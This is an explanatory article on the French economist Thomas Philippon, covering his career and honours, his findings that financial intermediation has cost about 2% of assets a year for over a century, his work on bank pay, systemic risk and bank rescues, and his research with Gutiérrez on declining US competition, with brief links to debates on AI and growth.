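# Thomas Philippon: career, research and the link to debates on AI and growth

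## Education, academic career, policy posts and honours

Thomas Philippon is a French economist who holds the Max L. Heine chair of finance at New York University's Stern School of Business. His research combines macroeconomics and finance. He became known among economists for papers on the cost of bankruptcy, accounting fraud and pay in banking, and for finding that a unit of financial services costs about as much today as it did in the late nineteenth century. *The Great Reversal* (2019), a book on weakening competition in the United States, brought him a wider readership. Since 2022 he has also argued that total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour used do not explain, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. That claim brought him into the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and growth, because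 it bears on forecasts that AI will make economies grow many times faster.

### Education and doctoral thesis

Philippon earned a physics degree in 1997 from École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris that trains many of France's senior officials and executives, and a master's in economics in 1998. *Thomas Philippon*, his official NYU Stern biography, lists the master's under DELTA-EHESS, a Paris research centre. Other accounts name the Paris School of Economics, which did not yet exist in 1998 and which DELTA later joined. He then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a doctorate. Two years before finishing it, he published a paper with Francis Kramarz on how payroll-tax subsidies affect the employment of minimum-wage workers, which was being debated in France at the time.

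Philippon completed his thesis, *Three essays in macroeconomics*, in 2003, supervised by the macroeconomists Olivier Blanchard and Ricardo Caballero. The thesis covers largely unrelated problems. Blanchard, who later became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), continued to write with Philippon.

The first essay is about how the control of firms affects booms and slumps. Owners who hand control to insiders get more initiative from them, but they also run a risk, because insiders like to expand a firm beyond its most profitable size. This expansion hurts shareholders but can help the economy, because firms that face little competition hold back output to keep prices up, which leaves them smaller than is best for society. Philippon shows that, under assumptions he considers plausible, owners do best to hand over control when demand is high. Control therefore loosens in booms,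 which increases investment and hiring and makes the boom larger.

A less obvious result is that greater volatility in individual firms can make the whole economy less volatile. Philippon offers evidence consistent with this, but that is a weak test of such a model because many other things can steady an economy while its firms become more volatile. He returned to the rise in firm-level volatility in a 2005 paper with Diego Comin.

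In the second essay he tries to explain why European unemployment rose from the 1970s and later fell, using two changes: tougher competition in product markets and the integration of capital markets. Both should raise output in the long run. But where unions bargain over wages collectively, they need time to understand how firms' circumstances have changed, and jobs disappear if they keep asking for wages that suited firms facing less competition. Unemployment falls again once the unions have adjusted, so the same changes explain both the rise and the fall. The length of the adjustment should depend on how much labour and capital trust each other, and Philippon finds that unemployment rose more and turned around later in countries with less trust. The number of European countries is small, however, and years of unemployment may themselves reduce trust, so the correlation does not establish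 the direction of causation. He pursued the point in a paper with Blanchard on the quality of labour relations, last revised in 2006, and then in a 2007 book on work in France.

In the third essay, on international finance, Philippon tested the conventional view that a country that ties its currency to the dollar must also accept American interest rates, while a floating currency can absorb some of the shock through the exchange rate. He compared how interest rates and exchange rates in several emerging economies responded to changes in US rates and in bond spreads, the extra interest that lenders charge emerging-market borrowers for risk. Interest rates in Hong Kong, which pegs its currency to the US dollar, reacted much more strongly to both than those in Singapore, which lets its currency move. The comparison of Mexico with Argentina, which pegged its currency to the dollar for years,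 was less clear. Mexican interest rates seemed to react less than Argentine ones to US rates, as expected, but they reacted about as much to bond spreads. The Mexican exchange rate moved as well, so floating protected Mexico only partly.

MIT awarded him its Robert M. Solow Prize for research and teaching in the year he finished his PhD. The *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading journal, also chose him for its annual tour, which introduces promising new PhDs to European economics departments.

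### Academic posts

Philippon joined Stern in 2003 and has stayed there. He started as an assistant professor, according to the World Economic Forum's *Thomas Philippon*. That is the usual first post for a new PhD, and NYU Stern still called him an associate professor in a biography written after his year of leave in 2012–13. A 2017 biographical note from the European Central Bank (ECB), also titled *Thomas Philippon*, lists him as arriving as Professor of Finance, which is almost certainly a mistake. He became a full professor in 2014. He received the Heine chair later still. The ECB's note gives his title only as "Professor of Finance", but he held the chair by February 2020, when he visited Princeton to lecture on *The Great Reversal*, as Princeton Economics reported.

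He has held visiting positions at Columbia, Chicago, Yale and Princeton, and is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research.

Philippon's research has followed current events fairly closely, as the list of papers on his research page, *Thomas Philippon*, shows. After the crash of 2008 he worked on how to rescue banks, after the euro crisis on Greek debt, and in 2020 on lockdowns. His research on the growth and pay of the finance industry is the exception. Its first versions are dated 2007 in RePEc's *Thomas Philippon*, an entry in a standard index of economics papers. That was a year before Lehman Brothers failed and the size of Wall Street became a matter of public debate. His work on competition, most of it with Germán Gutiérrez, began appearing in 2016, and *Additive Growth*, his paper on productivity, followed in 2022.

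### Policy posts

On 17 April 2012, five days before the first round of the French presidential election, *Le Monde* published an appeal for the Socialist candidate, François Hollande, signed by Philippon and other economists. Hollande won, and Philippon took leave from Stern for the 2012–13 academic year to work as senior economic adviser to the new finance minister, Pierre Moscovici.

None of his official biographies lists the files he handled there, so it is unclear whether he worked on the measure closest to his own research, a bill "on the separation and regulation of banking activities". The government presented it in December 2012 to meet Hollande's campaign promises, and the National Assembly passed an amended version two months later, according to Scialom and Giraud's *Pour une réforme bancaire plus ambitieuse* (2013). The paper, written for the think tank Terra Nova, called for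 a bolder reform.

Philippon's next French post was on the board of the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution, which supervises banks and insurance companies and checks that they can absorb losses. He served from 2014 to 2019 and also chaired its scientific committee. While on the board, he wrote a paper with Boubacar Camara and Pierre Pessarossi, published by the Banque de France in 2017, that back-tested the European stress tests. Stress tests are one of the main tools of European bank supervision. Supervisors use them to project how banks would fare in a slump, and back-testing compares those projections with what later happened.

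In the United States, Philippon joined the Monetary Policy Advisory Panel of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2015 and has since left it. The panel gives outside advice on monetary policy to the bank, whose president is the only head of a regional reserve bank who always has a vote on US interest rates.

He is now an academic adviser to the Financial Stability Board and the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the large economies use the Board to agree on common standards, including rules for winding up large banks that fail. Philippon and Olivier Wang published a proposal on that subject in 2023. The Hong Kong institute studies monetary policy and finance, with a focus on Hong Kong and the rest of Asia.

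### Lockdowns and French public finances

Philippon has also advised governments from outside, including in a 2020 policy brief with Blanchard and Jean Pisani-Ferry, a French economist and the first director of Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. According to RePEc, both Bruegel and the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington published it. *A new policy toolkit is needed as countries exit COVID-19 lockdowns* argues that the measures governments had used to support a closed economy would not suit one that was reopening. The same year, Philippon wrote an academic paper on how to support businesses efficiently during and after lockdowns, and another, with Callum Jones and Venky Venkateswaran, that modelled how much social distancing and working from home a government should aim for.

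Philippon has studied public debt since the euro crisis. He analysed the Greek collapse with Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Dimitri Vayanos, and the role of borrowing in the eurozone's recession with Philippe Martin. This research informs his comments on French budgets. On 13 October 2024 the weekly *Le Point* published an interview with him about the 2025 budget, with a headline taken from his remark that retirees were the elephant in the room.

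Two years later, in early October 2026, investors were selling French government debt ahead of an election, a lame-duck government was in office, and large demonstrations were under way, Ruberry (2026) reported in *French budget crisis worsens amid student protests*. Ma (2026), in *'Fantasy economics' hit reality*, linked the protests to pensions: pension costs had forced cuts elsewhere in the budget, notably in education, and high-school students were protesting over their learning conditions. By that account, Philippon's 2024 remark has held up. NPR, the American public radio network, interviewed him on 30 October 2026 for a piece on the protests and the bond market titled "Is This How the Great International Borrowing Spree Ends?"

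### Honours

Several of Philippon's prizes were for individual works. The French association of human-resources directors gave his book on French labour relations its Stylo d'Or for 2007. In 2008 he and Heitor Almeida won the Brattle Prize, awarded by the *Journal of Finance* for its best corporate finance paper, for showing that the usual estimates understate the cost of financial distress, because firms tend to get into trouble when times are bad for everyone. He and Simi Kedia won the *Review of Financial Studies*' Michael Brennan Award for a paper on the economics of fraudulent accounting. NYU Stern dates that award to 2010, and the sources that give 2009 are probably using the date of the paper, which came out in June 2009.

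In 2009 he received two honours for his work as a whole. The Cercle des économistes and *Le Monde* named him best young French economist, and the Kiel Institute for the World Economy in Germany elected him a Global Economic Fellow.

Philippon won the 2013 Bernácer Prize, which goes each year to a European economist under 40 for outstanding work in macroeconomics and finance. He was the third Stern professor to win it in four years, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Thomas Philippon is awarded the 2013 Bernácer Prize* (2014). At the ceremony, Banco de España (2014) described the prize's namesake, Germán Bernácer, as the first director of its research department and a pioneer of monetary theory who struggled to get the recognition he deserved.

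Vítor Constâncio, then vice-president of the ECB, presented the award in Madrid on 3 November 2014. In *Thomas Philippon's contribution to macro-finance*, Constâncio (2014) highlighted Philippon's work on how governments should step in when credit markets freeze or banks carry too much debt, and on whether the finance industry is efficient and its high pay draws talented people away from other work. He repeatedly stressed the practical use of this research. Philippon and Vasiliki Skreta had analysed how firms may turn down public help for fear of looking weak, and Constâncio recalled that the ECB had faced the same worry among bankers over long-term loans it announced in December 2011. He raised no objections to the research, as is usual in a prize speech, but his comparison with the ECB's own lending is good evidence that central bankers had found a use for it.

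Also in 2014, the IMF named Philippon one of 25 economists under 45 who were "shaping the way we think about the global economy", in the ECB's wording. NYU Stern shortens this to the "top 25 economists under 45", which makes the list sound more like a ranking than it was. In 2020 he became a fellow of the Econometric Society, an international association for mathematical and statistical economics whose fellows elect new ones.

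## What the finance industry costs, and how to handle failing banks

Banks, insurers, brokers and fund managers move money from savers to people and firms that need it, which economists call financial intermediation. Philippon's best-known finding about it is that in the United States it costs up to 2 cents a year for each dollar of financial assets, about the same as in the 1880s.

### The unit cost of financial intermediation

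Intermediation has no posted price. For example, a bank that pays depositors 1% and charges borrowers 4% doesn't bill anyone for the difference. Philippon (2015), in *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, therefore uses the finance industry's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) as his measure of what society pays for intermediation. This is what customers pay in interest margins, fees and commissions, minus what the industry spends on supplies from other industries. The remainder is the wages and profits earned in finance.

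He then adds up what society gets for the money, including company shares, the debts of firms and households, and liquidity, meaning deposits and similar assets that people can quickly turn into cash. Dividing the industry's income by this total gives the unit cost.

Over about 130 years, the finance industry's income as a share of GDP varied widely. It was high in the 1920s, low in the 1960s and high again after 1980. Most of these swings followed the quantity of assets. The unit cost stayed at 1.5% to 2% of assets a year, and Philippon finds constant returns to scale, so handling twice as many assets costs twice as much.

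Finance's share of GDP can rise while its unit cost stays the same. In an economy with a GDP of $100 billion and $200 billion of financial assets, a finance industry that earns $4 billion makes up 4% of GDP and has a unit cost of 2% of assets. If assets double to $400 billion while GDP stays the same, and the industry earns $8 billion, its share of GDP doubles to 8% but its unit cost is still 2%. If computers halved the unit cost to 1%, the industry would earn only $4 billion and its share would stay at 4%.

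Economists had good reason to expect the unit cost of finance to fall, because much of finance consists of keeping records and processing information, which computers have made vastly cheaper. In a draft of the paper, Philippon (2011) called his result surprising and made a stronger claim than he later would. He wrote that the unit cost was higher than a century before, and that more trading, of doubtful value to society, seemed to have cancelled out the gains from information technology. Philippon (2012) still listed a rise over the previous 30 years among his main findings, but he left it out of the published abstract. The remaining claim, that the cost has not fallen, is more modest but still awkward for the industry.

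The average cost of lending can rise simply because borrowers change. Lending to a start-up takes more work than lending to a railway with a long record. Suppose a safe loan costs 1% of its value a year to arrange and monitor, and a risky one costs 5%. With $150 billion of safe loans and $50 billion of risky ones, the industry spends $4 billion, or 2% of the total. If the mix shifts to $100 billion of each, it spends $6 billion, or 3%, although neither kind of loan has become more expensive. Counting each risky dollar as five safe ones corrects for this shift, and the cost is then 1% in both cases.

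Philippon adjusts the unit cost of finance for changes in the firms and households that use it, and he finds that the adjustments matter a good deal. They matter most in the 1920s and after 1980, when many young firms were selling shares for the first time and investors bought a lot of risky corporate debt. Accounting for borrowers who are harder to serve lowers the unit cost in those periods relative to the middle of the century, but it does not reveal the long decline that cheaper computing should have produced.

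The main objection is that dollars of assets are a poor measure of what finance produces. A bank deposit today comes with instant transfers and a payment card, and a saver can spread a small sum across hundreds of companies. If these services have improved enough, the true price of finance has fallen in a way the series doesn't capture. In response, Philippon counts liquidity as a separate output and adjusts for the difficulty of the borrowers. Finance's income and assets also rose, fell and rose again closely together, which suggests that he is measuring something real. But this doesn't rule out slow, steady improvement, because customers could get a little more for their 2% each decade without the ratio changing. The result is therefore better evidence about the cost per dollar handled than about the benefit per dollar.

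### Pay in finance, 1909 to 2006

Wages are a large part of that cost. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared finance with the rest of the nonfarm private economy. They combined the national industry accounts, which begin in 1929, with older wage series going back to 1909. For education, they used the census and, from the late 1960s, a large household survey. There are no schooling data for 1910 to 1930, so they estimated education in those years from people's occupations.

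Until 1933, finance workers earned over 50% more than other workers on average. The gap shrank from the mid-1930s and had almost disappeared by 1980. It then widened again, and by 2000 was almost exactly back at its 1930 level. Education levels and job complexity in finance followed the same pattern.

To see how much of the pay gap schooling explains, Philippon and Reshef calculated a benchmark wage for finance. They multiplied the difference in the share of educated workers between finance and other industries by the college wage premium. For example, if finance had 20 percentage points more educated workers and the premium were 60%, its average wage should be 12% higher than elsewhere. Actual pay minus this benchmark was 42% of the average wage elsewhere in 1933, −3% in 1980 and 51% in 2005.

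Philippon and Reshef tested whether finance pays more because it hires abler people with the same diplomas. They followed individuals from one year to the next, including those who moved into or out of finance. The premium still appeared in the mid-1980s, but its increase was only about a third as large as in the comparison between different people. After a correction for workers whom the survey had assigned to the wrong industry, the increase was nearly the same size as in that comparison. The correction assumes an error rate of 2%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that hidden ability explains the whole premium, but it does not establish how much ability explains.

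Risk explains more of the premium, because finance jobs became less secure, and pay came later in a career and varied more between people. Philippon and Reshef estimate that the 50% premium was worth only 20% to 30% to workers who dislike risk. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they attributed 30% to 50% of the wage gap in the recent period to rents, which is pay above what it would take to attract the same workers.

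The premium was far larger for chief executives, who earned about 250% more in finance than elsewhere. The growing size of financial firms explained only about a fifth of that gap. The long-run figures for executives are weakly supported because the sample contains only one financial firm until 1963.

Philippon and Reshef give deregulation the largest role in the U-shaped pattern. To build their index, they start with the share of Americans living in states that let banks open branches freely, then subtract a score for each of three restrictions: the separation of commercial from investment banking (under the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933), ceilings on interest rates, and the separation of banks from insurers. On their own, changes in the index over five years account for 40% of the changes in relative education over the next five years and 23% of those in relative wages.

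The link with education holds when they add other explanations, such as share issues, corporate defaults, foreign assets and tax rates. The link with wages falls by about two-thirds and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The wage link stays strong when they compare levels instead of changes, but there are few independent cases because the century includes only one great tightening and one great loosening.

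The timing supports their argument. Finance was already investing heavily in computers in the 1960s, yet relative pay did not rise until deregulation began around 1980. Crises do not explain the pattern either, since Congress tightened the rules after the crash of 1929 and loosened them after the troubles of the late 1970s. Philippon and Reshef also cite a study by Wurgler that found a similar rise in finance pay in Britain, which also deregulated, but none in France or Germany. Deregulation therefore looks like a cause of the return of highly skilled, highly paid staff, though its share of the pay premium is uncertain. Philippon and Reshef do not claim to know whether those people would have done more good elsewhere.

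### Measuring a bank's danger to the system

Healthy banks can take over the lending of a single rival that runs short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. But when most banks run short at the same time, no one can replace their lending, and the damage spreads to firms and households. Bank owners bear their own losses but not this wider harm, so they take more risk than is good for everyone else.

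*Measuring Systemic Risk* (2017), which Philippon wrote with Acharya, Pedersen and Matthew Richardson, turns this idea into a measure. A bank's "systemic expected shortfall" is the amount of capital it can expect to lack when the whole system lacks capital. The shortfall increases with the bank's leverage (its borrowing relative to its capital) and with its losses in the system's worst outcomes.

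Suppose three banks each need $8 billion of capital to operate safely. The first has $12 billion and would lose $3 billion in a general crisis, leaving it with enough. The second has $10 billion and would lose $6 billion, leaving it $4 billion short. The third also has $10 billion and is just as likely to lose $6 billion, but its losses come when other banks are doing well. A supervisor looking at each bank separately would rate the second and third as equally risky, even though only the second adds to a systemic crisis.

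In the 2012 version of *Measuring Systemic Risk*, the four economists propose taxing banks according to this shortfall, so that each one pays for the danger it creates. They also report that the measure predicted which large financial firms would do badly in regulators' stress tests and lose most of their share value in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. That is encouraging, but Acharya and colleagues first circulated the paper in March 2010 and had designed the measure with that crisis in view, so a later crisis would be a harder test. The measure has at least been easy to use. Institutional Investor's *NYU Economists Find Way to Spot Systemic Risks* described a free, real-time version on the website of NYU Stern's volatility lab.

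### Making banks compete for rescue

A tax works before a crisis, but once one has begun, governments face a credibility problem. They want banks to believe that no rescue will come, because banks that expect one have less reason to be careful. But if the banking system is about to collapse, a rescue does less harm than doing nothing, and because everyone knows this in advance, nobody believes a government that says it won't rescue banks.

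Philippon and Wang (2023), in *Let the Worst One Fail*, accept that the government will spend whatever the system needs, but propose changing which banks receive the money. Suppose that ten banks need $50 billion between them. If each gets $5 billion however it has behaved, a bank gains nothing by being prudent. If the five banks that performed best get $10 billion each and the other five get nothing, the government spends the same total, but a bank near the middle gains $10 billion by ranking fifth instead of sixth. Each bank therefore has a reason to be safer than its rivals, even though all of them know that the system will survive.

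This threat is credible because carrying it out costs the government nothing extra. The money still goes into the banking system, and Philippon and Wang's 2021 draft allows stronger banks to take over the weakest. In their model, the contest gives banks the same incentives they would have if the government could keep its word. It also weakens the temptation, common under ordinary bailouts, for banks to take the same risks as everyone else in the hope of failing together.

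Philippon and Wang show that the scheme still performs well when banks differ in size and cannot fully replace one another, which answers two obvious objections. Putting it into practice would be harder, because officials would have to rank banks fairly in the middle of a panic, when the value of many assets is in dispute, and then resist pressure from the losers. In theory, the scheme removes a government's financial reason to go back on its word, but the government may still have political reasons to do so.

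### New technology and the price of finance

Cheaper competitors should be able to challenge an industry that has kept its price near 2% for so long. Philippon's *The FinTech Opportunity* is about firms that use new technology to offer financial services. RePEc dates its first versions to 2016 and lists a 2017 edition from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* followed in 2019. His unit cost series is a demanding standard for such firms, because a low fee on one product helps society little if the industry recovers the income on another.

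Bloomberg Opinion columnist Paul J. Davies uses fund management as an example in *AI Threatens Finance's Perpetual Profit Machine* (Davies, 2026). He wrote the column on 11 February 2026, after Anthropic's work on teaching its Claude models financial modelling had unsettled bankers and analysts. Cheap index funds have taken business from traditional managers, but hedge funds and private capital charge more for complex products. Citing Boston Consulting Group, Davies puts the fund industry's revenue at 34 cents per $100 of assets in 2024, down from 36 cents in 2005.

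Davies takes only one finding from Philippon, that intermediation has cost close to 2% of financial assets since the late 1880s. Davies uses it as evidence that finance always finds new ways to get paid, and mostly expects the industry to survive AI as well. In the version that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Davies draws the headline's darker possibility from the strategist Viktor Shvets, who warns that AI could remove the need for most labour. If people then lived on a guaranteed basic income, Davies reasons, they would have little reason to save for retirement or borrow for a house, and finance could shrink fast. Davies admits to having no idea whether this will happen.

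That forecast concerns how much finance people will want, whereas Philippon measured what each unit costs. If the $400 billion of assets in the earlier example shrank to $100 billion and the unit cost stayed at 2%, the industry's income would fall from $8 billion to $2 billion. Whether AI will lower the unit cost is a separate question. Earlier computers did not, which is a reason for doubt, but Philippon published the series in 2015, long before banks had software that could do much of an analyst's work.

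## Competition and labour relations: his two main books

Philippon's first book for general readers, *Le Capitalisme d'héritiers* ("the capitalism of heirs", 2007), is about work in France. According to Readzis' e-book listing, Philippon attributes the country's long-running mass unemployment mainly to bad relations at work. Employees are dissatisfied and distrustful, unions are confrontational, and managers are conservative. He traces the management problem to how French firms choose their leaders, with inheritance and social background often counting for more than talent. He rejects the common explanation that the French don't value work, since they value it slightly more than other Europeans do, and argues that rigid laws and taxes cannot explain the unemployment on their own.

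The link between distrust and unemployment in his thesis, which he pursued with Blanchard, supports part of this argument but provides no evidence about heirs. Family control might worsen labour relations, or families might keep control because outside managers cope badly with a hostile workforce.

*The Great Reversal* (2019) is a much larger project, based on several years of papers with Germán Gutiérrez. It starts with the question of why mobile-phone plans cost so much more in the United States than in Europe. Philippon told Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that laptops, flights and internet connections were cheaper in America when he arrived at MIT in 1999. Twenty years later, according to figures he gave in another interview, Schechter's *The Lack of Competition Has Deprived American Workers of $1.25 Trillion*, an average broadband connection cost $68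 a month in the United States and $31 in France.

He argues that American firms have faced less competition since about 2000, mainly because lobbying and weak enforcement protected them, while European governments opened their markets. The French reviewer Hautcoeur (2021), in *Du danger des monopoles*, found his argument relentless, though he thought other disciplines could take it further. Economists who study market power have been more divided.

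### Concentration and profits

Gutiérrez and Philippon (2018) report in *How European Markets Became Free* that profits in the United States rose by 5 percentage points of value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) over about 20 years, while labour's share fell by 5 points. They found that both stayed stable in Europe. Concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms, also rose in most American industries.

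Philippon at first described European concentration as flat. A study by Bajgar and colleagues, which includes private firms and treats companies under common ownership as one, found a moderate increase. The average share of the eight largest firms rose from 21.5% to 25.1% in Europe and from 30.3% to 38.4% in North America. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon cite these figures in *From Good to Bad Concentration* (2019). Concentration still rose more in North America, but the contrast is less sharp than Philippon first described.

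A deeper problem is that concentration is a poor measure of market power. Eeckhout (2021), in *Book Review*, praises *The Great Reversal* highly but objects to how much it relies on concentration. The better measure is the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Tougher competition can drive weak firms out and leave an industry more concentrated, with lower markups. Industry codes also group together firms that don't compete, and the size of a market can range from a few blocks for a coffee shop to a whole city for a furniture chain.

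Some economists go further and argue that national figures hide growing local competition. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that concentration fell locally while it rose nationally, as would happen if national chains opened branches next to independent shops. Eeckhout thinks this result follows mechanically from how concentration is measured. If a growing city goes from ten equal furniture shops to twenty, measured concentration halves, even if every shop keeps the same markup. This makes the local figures weak evidence against Philippon, but the same reasoning also weakens the national figures he uses.

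### The missing investment

High profits should encourage firms to expand. In *Investmentless Growth*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) found that this link had weakened. American businesses outside finance put 20% of their net operating surplus (roughly their profits before interest and income tax) into net investment from 1962 to 2001, but only 10% from 2002 to 2015.

Gutiérrez and Philippon used Tobin's Q to test whether firms had good reasons to hold back investment, such as poor prospects or expensive capital. Q is the market value of a firm's capital divided by what it would cost to replace. If investors will pay $130 million for capital that costs $100 million, Q is 1.3 and building more looks worthwhile. In the simplest version of the theory, the capital stock grows at a rate of (Q − 1)/γ, where γ measures how costly it is to expand quickly. With a γ of 10, a Q of 1.3 implies growth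 of 3% a year. Poor prospects or expensive capital would lower Q as well as investment, but Q was high.

They estimated the relationship between Q and investment for 1990 to 2001 and used it to predict investment in the following years. By 2015, the accumulated shortfall in actual investment was more than 10% of the capital stock.

Market power can explain why firms are highly valued but invest little. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10 each, and each unit costs $6 to make, including the cost of capital. Its profit is $400. To sell 120 units it would have to cut its price to $9, and its profit would fall to $360. The firm is profitable and therefore valuable, but it has no reason to expand. In a competitive industry, a rival would build the extra capacity because $9 still covers the cost.

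Gutiérrez and Philippon tested eight explanations across industries and firms. They found no support for credit shortages but strong support for three others: less competition, changes in corporate governance, and a shift towards intangible assets such as software and research. The governance result concerns funds that hold shares in many companies and rarely trade them. Firms with more of these owners paid out more to shareholders and invested less.

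Intangibles are the most serious rival explanation. National accounts miss part of what firms spend on them, so measured investment is too low and measured Q too high. Gutiérrez and Philippon estimate that intangibles explain a quarter to a third of the gap. They attribute the rest to concentration and governance, noting that measured intangible investment had also weakened since about 2000.

Strauss, using data on listed companies, finds lower investment rates across advanced economies, which seems hard to explain by American competition policy. Philippon replies with evidence from a study he wrote with Döttling and Gutiérrez, in which they found that low investment in Europe coincided with a low Q. Unlike American firms, European firms were investing about as much as their market values implied.

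*Investmentless Growth* did not claim to establish cause and effect between competition and investment. An industry expecting strong demand attracts both new firms and more investment, so the two can move together even if competition has no effect on investment. In *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.*, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2017) therefore looked for changes in competition that had little to do with expected demand.

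One was the surge of Chinese imports. Leading American manufacturers exposed to it invested more, especially in research and development, but weaker firms closed, and the effect on total domestic investment was slightly negative. The shock also affected only about a tenth of the private economy outside finance.

The stock-market boom of the late 1990s provided a broader test. Easy money drew many new firms into some industries and few into others, and these differences were unrelated to past or later growth in sales and productivity. Industries that gained fewer new firms became more concentrated and invested less in later years, and most of the difference came from their largest firms. Investment also fell after large mergers suddenly increased concentration.

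None of these tests is decisive. The merger test, for example, assumes that nothing else important changed abruptly when the deals went through. But each test has a different weakness, and all of them suggest that leading firms invest more when they face competition. Together they are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence that lost competition explains most of a national shortfall in investment.

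### Superstars or protected incumbents

Concentration might have risen because the best firms got better. David Autor and colleagues argue that customers now compare prices and quality more easily, so the most productive "superstar" firms win most of the market. Eeckhout's research with De Loecker and Unger partly supports this. They found that about two-thirds of the increase in the average American markup came from high-markup firms gaining market share, and the rest from higher markups at individual firms.

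Philippon gives his fullest answer in his paper with Covarrubias and Gutiérrez, which starts from the different predictions of the two accounts. If efficient firms are expanding, concentrating industries should see faster productivity growth, falling prices, heavy investment by the leaders, and exits by weaker firms. If barriers are protecting incumbents, concentration should come with higher prices, weak investment and slow productivity growth, and the same firms should stay on top.

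In the 1990s, concentration was associated with rising productivity, falling prices and high investment, especially in intangibles. Philippon's usual example is Walmart, which grew by undercutting less efficient shops. After 2000, concentration's correlation with productivity turned negative and its correlation with prices turned positive. Investment fell relative to Q, and leading firms kept their positions for longer. Estimates of returns to scale stayed stable, although they should have risen if technology were giving large firms a growing advantage.

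Covarrubias and colleagues then sorted industries statistically, using many indicators of competition. Computer manufacturing fitted the efficient pattern best, while telecoms, banking and airlines fitted the pattern of barriers. Some industries, including the one that contains pharmaceuticals, scored high on both. The efficient pattern dominated in 1997, but by 2012 the pattern of barriers explained more.

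The mixed industries matter because a firm can become more efficient and harder to challenge at the same time. A patent, for example, may reward a useful invention and also keep competitors out. Covarrubias and colleagues acknowledge this, so their argument is about whether efficiency or barriers to competition have been the stronger force since 2000.

Eeckhout objects to much of this evidence on technical grounds. Concentration, prices and productivity all depend on the same underlying costs and tastes, so regressing one on another does not isolate the effect of concentration. Specialists in industrial economics gave up such regressions in the 1980s for this reason. Covarrubias and colleagues reduce the problem by checking several predictions together, because one hidden factor is less likely to produce the whole pattern. They still work mostly with industry averages, whereas Eeckhout finds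 that most of the change occurs within industries, where a few firms have very high markups and the typical firm's markup has not changed. Their results make it unlikely that efficiency alone explains the period after 2000, but they do not show how much of any particular leader's market power comes from barriers.

### Entry, lobbying and enforcement

High profits should also attract new competitors, who then bring the profits down. Economists of the Chicago School, whose ideas shaped American antitrust policy from the 1970s, relied on this mechanism when they argued that governments rarely needed to worry about monopoly. Philippon thinks they were roughly right about the 1970s and 1980s, when more firms entered the more profitable industries. Since 2000, he told Schechter, the correlation between profits and entry has been close to zero. He and Gutiérrez wrote a 2019 paper on the subject,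 *The Failure of Free Entry*.

Philippon considers the entry of new firms the most useful single indicator of competition. If an industry is very profitable for years and none enter, something is probably keeping them out. He also thinks a focus on entry could appeal to both American parties, because the barrier may be a bad regulation, a dominant firm's conduct or, often, both.

He blames politics for much of the change. American federal lobbying costs more than twice as much as lobbying of the European Union's institutions. A firm with 10% higher sales spends about 6% more on lobbying in the United States, compared with about 1.5% more in Europe. Gutiérrez and Philippon also cite Christine Mahoney's study of 47 policy disputes, in which 89% of American corporations got what they wanted while 60% of citizen groups failed. In Europe, business and citizen groups succeeded at similar rates.

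Enforcement weakened over the same period. By their count, in a paper last revised in August 2020, the US Department of Justice had brought ten cases against firms for abusing a dominant position since 1990, only one of them since 2000.

Their evidence on regulation is less consistent. In *Investmentless Growth*, a general index of federal rules did not directly explain low investment, though industries with growing regulation did become more concentrated. Philippon concedes that lobbying data are poor. European firms, for example, did not have to join the register that supplies the EU figures. The difference in lobbying spending is too large for such errors to explain, but it doesn't show how much of the lost competition lobbying caused.

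### Why Europe went the other way

European governments had long protected national companies, so it is odd that they created some of the world's toughest competition authorities. Gutiérrez and Philippon explain this with a model of how politicians design a regulator.

In the model, a regulator weighs consumers' interests against politicians' wishes. Politicians care about consumers too, but lobbying makes them care about a favoured industry's profits as well. The designers choose the weight on politicians' wishes, θ, from 0, where the regulator considers only consumers, to 1, where it does whatever politicians ask. A country acting alone sets θ to match its politicians' bias towards industry.

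When two countries share a regulator, each worries that the other will capture it. French politicians might like to influence decisions in favour of French companies, but they more strongly dislike the idea of German politicians doing the same for German ones. Both countries therefore accept a lower θ than either would choose at home. Small countries have the strongest reason to insist on the regulator's independence, because they would lose most fights over influence.

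The authors' main example is the proposed merger of Siemens' and Alstom's train businesses. Germany and France pressed the European Commission to approve it, but the Commission blocked it in 2019, and the other member states supported the decision.

Several of the model's predictions match the data. The Commission's competition department gets the best possible score on three of four OECD indicators, including freedom from government interference. It scores better than the American agencies and every national authority in the EU. Countries with weaker institutions improved more after joining the common system. In 1998 Poland and Turkey had equally high entry barriers, but over the next 15 years Poland reduced its barriers much further. The theory is a persuasive explanation of why the rules were strict, though Gutiérrez and Philippon built it after seeing the outcome.

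They also tested whether stricter rules and freer entry lowered prices. The clearest case is the French mobile phone market, where three companies charged €45 to €65 a month for a smartphone plan with limited data. Free Mobile obtained a licence in 2011 and offered unlimited calls and data for €20. Within six months its rivals also offered €20 plans. French communication services went from 15% more expensive than American ones to 25% cheaper in about three years.

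They estimated changes in markups across industries by comparing prices with wages and productivity. Markups in the EU fell by around 10% relative to American ones after 2000, and they fell most where countries had removed restrictions. Cutting a country's regulation score from 2 to 1.5, on a scale where lower means freer, predicts a fall in markups of about 6.5% four years later. Comparing each European industry with the same American industry removes the effect of shared technology. But the industries with detailed regulation scores are mostly services such as telecoms, transport, energy and law, so the result is weaker evidence about manufacturing.

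Eeckhout rejects the contrast between the US and Europe altogether. In his data on listed companies, markups rose in both places between 1980 and 2000, were flat until 2010, and then rose again. Philippon's European data mostly start in 2000, just as markups stopped rising in both places. Eeckhout also points to dominant European firms such as the brewer AB InBev and Zara's owner, Inditex. If market power rose as much in Europe despite stricter antitrust enforcement, technology must be an important part of the explanation on both continents.

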